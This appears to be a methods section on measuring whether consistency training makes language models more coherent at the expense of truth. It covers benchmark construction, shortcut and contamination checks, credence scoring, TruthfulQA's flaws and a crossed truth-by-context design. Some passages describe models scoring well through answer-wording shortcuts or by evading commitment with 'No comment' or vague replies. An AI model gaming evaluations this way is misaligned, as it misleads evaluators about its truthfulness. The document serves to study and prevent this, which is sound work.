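The true and false versions of a statement should differ as little as possible. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) starts with 500 factual sentences and makes a small change to each. For example, "The Tobati language has an object-subject-verb word order" becomes false when the order changes to verb-subject-object. Two authors independently checked that the altered sentences were false. This method keeps length and topic nearly constant, but most of the falsehoods are isolated, so we also need coherent ones, such as popular misconceptions or invented claims with several supporting details.

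We should also leave out facts that the model never learned, since its answers about them are weak evidence of how it treats truth. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) screens for such facts by asking a model seven times whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and taking the most common answer. As a control, it includes statements that nobody can verify, which the model should label "unknown".

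Screening for statements the original model gets right can create a false result. Suppose the model is guessing on 100 statements. It gets about 50 right, and we keep those. When we ask about them again in new words, it gets about 25 right, so its accuracy appears to fall from 100% to 50% without any training. To avoid this, we should screen with one set of prompts and score every model, including the original, with another.

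The model may also have seen the test questions and their answers during training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M, 2026) sampled 513 questions from MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, and classified 13.8% as contaminated. Such checks can be wrong, and *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports both false positives and false negatives for those that show a model part of a test item and see whether it can supply the rest. Writing new questions and keeping them offline is safer. The questions can still be about old facts, because we only want to exclude memory of the answer key, not knowledge of the fact.

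Finally, the wording of an answer may reveal whether it is true. In HaluEval QA, a set of true and made-up answers, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) separated them with an AUROC of 0.973 using six features of the wording, such as length and the number of negations. We can run a similar classifier on our own statements before testing any model, and rewrite the statements if the classifier does better than chance.

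A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may have used a shortcut, or it may have inferred the question from the options. Given the options "soda can", "Styrofoam plates", "motor oil" and "medicine", it might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore also has models guess the question, and reports a shortcut only if they choose the right answer but guess the wrong question. Models also may not use an available shortcut when they can see the question. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested 12 models and found no sign that they relied on such shortcuts in that case.

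### Choosing a score

We can ask the model whether a statement is true, measure the probability it assigns to the text, or let it generate a free-form answer.

Yes/no probabilities are the easiest way to get a credence. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.10, with the rest going to openings such as "Well". We should divide the "yes" probability by the sum of the two, which gives 0.75, because the raw 0.30 would wrongly suggest disbelief. Some models also favour "yes" whatever the question. To correct for this, we can also ask about the claim's negation and, as CCS does, average the probability of "yes" for the claim with the probability of "no" for its negation. A model that gives "yes" 0.8 every time then correctly scores (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5.

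Calanzone and colleagues' consistency training used the same yes/no probabilities as this score, so it could improve the score without changing what the model writes when it answers freely.

Completion likelihood is the probability the model gives to the statement's text, or to its last few words. It needs no question, so it also works for models that don't follow instructions. But longer texts and rarer words get lower probabilities, whether or not the statement is true. Different wordings of the true answer also split its probability, so "the US", "the United States" and "America" might get 0.2 each, while "Canada" gets 0.25. We can add up the probabilities of the acceptable wordings, and if we can also list every false answer, we can use the aggregate share.

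Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, deal with length and word frequency by comparing a claim with itself. They measure its likelihood after an introduction that describes a factual statement and again after one that describes a non-factual statement. The evidence for the claim y is

E(y) = log q₁(y) − log q₀(y),

where q₁ is its probability after the factual introduction and q₀ its probability after the other. If the logarithms are −20 and −21, the evidence is 1, which corresponds to a credence of 0.73. A claim with rarer words might have −40 and −41. Its evidence is the same, because the effect of the rare words cancels out.

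The test used 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. Calibration error is the gap between a method's credences and how often the statements are true.

| Score | AUROC in English | Average AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the text | 0.725 | 0.644 | 0.299 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.618 | 0.591 | 0.339 |
| "True" compared with "False" | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.206 |
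| Factual compared with non-factual introduction | 0.778 | 0.689 | 0.115 |

The comparison with "False" helped considerably. The last method had the lowest calibration error, but this is less impressive because its credences were rarely far from 0.5. Srey and colleagues divide the evidence by the number of tokens, so evidence of 1 spread over ten tokens gives a credence of only 0.52. The average Brier score was 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The method does rank statements fairly well.

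Generated answers are closest to what users see, but they are harder to grade. *TriEval* (2026) asked models for a single letter and counted Claude Haiku's answer as a failure because it gave the correct letter in a full sentence. In other cases, the answer itself is unclear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes replies that affirm a false statement while indirectly pushing back on it. The grading instructions that Slocum and colleagues used for implanted facts include an "ambiguous" verdict for answers that don't clearly show belief in either version.

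Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, recommend giving the grader a reference answer, so that it only has to compare that answer with the one being graded. They measured how well several grading methods agreed with a rule-based check on maths problems, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it had the reference answer. DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the reference answer, and multiple choice reached 0.26.

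A reasonable plan is to use yes/no credences as the main score and check them against generated answers on the same statements. The grader should count true answers, false answers and refusals to commit separately. Otherwise, a model that has merely become more cautious may look more truthful.

### TruthfulQA and its flaws

TruthfulQA is the best-known test of common human falsehoods. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, each written so that a misconception would lead some people to answer wrongly. In 2021, the best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to do worse. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its Gopher model, notes this trend across several model families. The usual explanation is that larger models imitate text better, including its errors. However, TruthfulQA's creators had chosen questions that GPT-3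 got wrong, which lowered that model's score in particular.

The trend has not lasted. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a post by the benchmark's team, reports that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable overall. A better score may therefore reflect more knowledge rather than a stronger tendency to state the truth.

In the original format, models write their own answers, and "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. A model that always gave this answer would get a perfect truthfulness score.

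Many researchers use a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA instead. In the original version, several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and the options include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Only one option can be correct, so a model can reject both without knowing anything about the song. The TruthfulQA team replaced this version with one that pairs a correct answer with a single incorrect one. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, which suggests that they had not been relying on this shortcut.

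The new version also has shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, and it chose correctly 83% of the time. Namjoo and colleagues reached 68.9% with their six features alone. The number of negations mattered most, which is partly unavoidable because the true answer to a question about a myth is often "no".

They also removed the pairs that most gave away the true answer, which left 476 of the 790. On this subset, the six features predicted the true answer only 52.2% of the time, and 14 models ranked in nearly the same order as on the full set. To test the effect of the cleaning, they wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the features typical of true ones. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B was right on 26.7% of these pairs when trained on the full TruthfulQA and on 45.0% when trained on the cleaned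 subset, which is still below chance.

TruthfulQA's standing is weaker than its place in widely used evaluation suites suggests. *TriEval* calls it one of the most reliable benchmarks of factual accuracy, but *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence of contamination. According to Namjoo and colleagues, the top model on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, with 66.9%. Such a small model would be unlikely to lead if the developers of the strongest models still submitted scores there. The questions are still a useful list of misconceptions to rewrite for a new test. But each question stands alone, so the benchmark doesn't test what a model does when other statements support the falsehood.

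### Crossing truth with context

To separate truth from consistency, we can take one target statement and independently vary whether it is true and whether its context supports or contradicts it. Comparing true and false sets of statements, each either consistent or inconsistent, is impossible because a set of true statements cannot be inconsistent.

| Target | Context: "Paris is in the same country as Lyon, which is in France" | Context: "Paris is in the same country as Milan, which is in Italy" |
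|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | true, supported | true, contradicted |
| "Paris is in Italy" | false, contradicted | false, supported |

The contradictions rely on the rule that a city is in only one country. Each item combines two targets with two contexts in every possible way. When we compare supported with contradicted targets, both groups contain the same sentences, so differences in length and word frequency cancel out. When we compare true with false targets, a difference could come from a bias in the model towards the word "France". A second item about Rome solves this, because "Italy" makes that target true and "France" makes it false.

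The prompt has to ask about the real world and warn that the passage may contain errors. *DePass* (2025) inserts a false statement into the prompts for TruthfulQA questions and asks for the best choice "according to the given information and your knowledge", so a model that repeats the falsehood may just be following the instruction.

We should also ask about each target with no context and with an unrelated passage of the same length. The first condition gives the model's baseline answers, and the second shows how much any extra text changes them. The context effect measures how much the model's answers depend on context. Some dependence is useful because a passage can correct an error or report something new, so whether the effect is good depends on how reliable the context is.

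### An example with invented numbers

The average credences below are invented, to show how the calculation works.

| Target and context | Before consistency training | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| True, supported | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| True, contradicted | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| False, supported | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| False, contradicted | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The truth effect is the average credence in true targets minus the average credence in false ones. Before training, it is (0.90 + 0.62)/2 − (0.48 + 0.15)/2 = 0.445. After training, it is (0.94 + 0.50)/2 − (0.66 + 0.08)/2 = 0.35.

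The context effect is the average credence in supported targets minus the average credence in contradicted ones. It rises from (0.90 + 0.48)/2 − (0.62 + 0.15)/2 = 0.305 to (0.94 + 0.66)/2 − (0.50 + 0.08)/2 = 0.51.

Training has made the model's credences fit their context better and the facts less well. Before training, its credence was higher in contradicted truths (0.62) than in supported falsehoods (0.48). After training, its credence was higher in supported falsehoods (0.66) than in contradicted truths (0.50). The order reverses exactly when the context effect exceeds the truth effect, because the truth effect minus the context effect equals the credence in contradicted truths minus the credence in supported falsehoods.

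A test that used only true contexts would have missed this. True contexts support the true targets and contradict the false ones, so the developer would compare 0.90 with 0.15 before training and 0.94 with 0.08 afterwards. The gap grows from 0.75 to 0.86, so the developer would conclude that consistency training had made the model more truthful.

### Published studies with parts of this design

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, come closest to the full design. They took school science questions with correct and incorrect answers, and put relevant facts before each answer. One example is the fact that New York is in the northern hemisphere, which supports "December" as the month with the shortest days and counts against "June". In another version, the prompt said that these facts were incorrect. They used probes to measure Llama 2 7B's credence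 in each answer.

| Answer | Facts affirmed | Facts denied |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Incorrect | 0.24 | 0.41 |

These averages come from a probe trained on answers with no facts preceding them. If we treat the denied facts as contradicting the correct answer and supporting the incorrect one, the truth effect is 0.36 and the context effect is 0.18. This treatment is an approximation, because denying a reason for "December" is not the same as giving a reason for "June".

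The test needs unrelated passages as a control because, in this study, an unrelated fact or a string of random characters changed the probe's credence about as much as a relevant fact did.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) paired both true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Fabricated citations made all seven models less accurate on true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points, but made three of them more accurate on false claims. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate rose by 15 points on true claims and fell by 6.5 points on false ones. The simplest explanation is that the fabricated citation made the model more likely to reject any claim, true or false. Testing only false claims would have made fabricated citations appear to help this model recognise falsehoods. But the design doesn't measure coherence, since a citation adds authority to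 a claim without supporting or contradicting its content.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) starts from 115 cases in which one of three small models had accepted a false claim, then presents true and false claims, each with and without independently verified evidence. It finds no reliable sign that the models' corrections followed the truth.

Other studies test only false statements. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. Replacing the false sentence with a coherent false passage raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 0.19. This is direct evidence that support makes a falsehood more persuasive, but we would need the same test with true statements to compare the effects of support and truth.

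Some evidence suggests that models treat false contexts differently from true ones. All six models in *"Lost-in-the-Later"* (2025) drew less on a passage when it was entirely counterfactual. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) found that passages which conflicted with a model's knowledge changed its truth direction more than passages which agreed with it. However, the conflicting passages averaged 82 words and the others 51, so length may explain part of the difference. A crossed test should match the lengths of its contexts.

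None of these studies compares a model before and after consistency training, so we can't tell from them whether such training would produce the pattern in the invented example.

### How many items the test needs

Each item gives one truth effect before training and one after, and the difference between them is the paired difference. The number of items we need depends on the smallest average difference d that we want to detect and on the standard deviation s of the differences:

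n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. If s is 0.3 and d is 0.05, then n = 7.85 × 0.09/0.0025, or about 283 pairs. With four combinations per item and two models, the test needs 2,264 credences, plus those for the control model and for the prompts with no context or unrelated context.

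About 79 items would be enough to detect the fall of 0.095 in the invented example. Detecting a difference of 0.025 would take about 1,130. The value of 0.3 is a guess, which we should check with a small pilot.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Twenty items about European capitals are not independent, because a model that is wrong about one may be wrong about others for the same reason. If the items come in groups of five and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, we need 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many items, or about 510.

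### What each result supports

The decision rule should separate "no change" from "not enough data". With 283 items, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.035 on either side of the estimate. We can call an effect unchanged if the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and say it rose or fell if the interval excludes zero and the estimate is at least 0.05 in either direction. Any other result is inconclusive. The changes in the table are relative to the model trained the same way without the penalty.

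| Consistency | Truth effect | Context effect | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Unchanged or falls | The penalty made the model favour truth more strongly on statements like these |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The model favours truth more strongly, but also relies more on context, so false contexts may still mislead it more |
| Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | The penalty made the model more consistent but not more truthful |
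| Rises | Unchanged | Rises | The model relies more on context, without a stronger or weaker preference for truth |
| Rises | Falls | Rises | The penalty favoured coherence at the expense of truth, as in the invented example |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | The model commits itself less, so check whether it avoids contradictions by being vague |
| Rises | Rises for yes/no credences but not for generated answers | Any | The penalty changed how the model answers yes/no questions, but perhaps not what it tells users |
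| Unchanged | Any | Any | The penalty did not work as intended, so the test can't show what greater consistency does to truthfulness |
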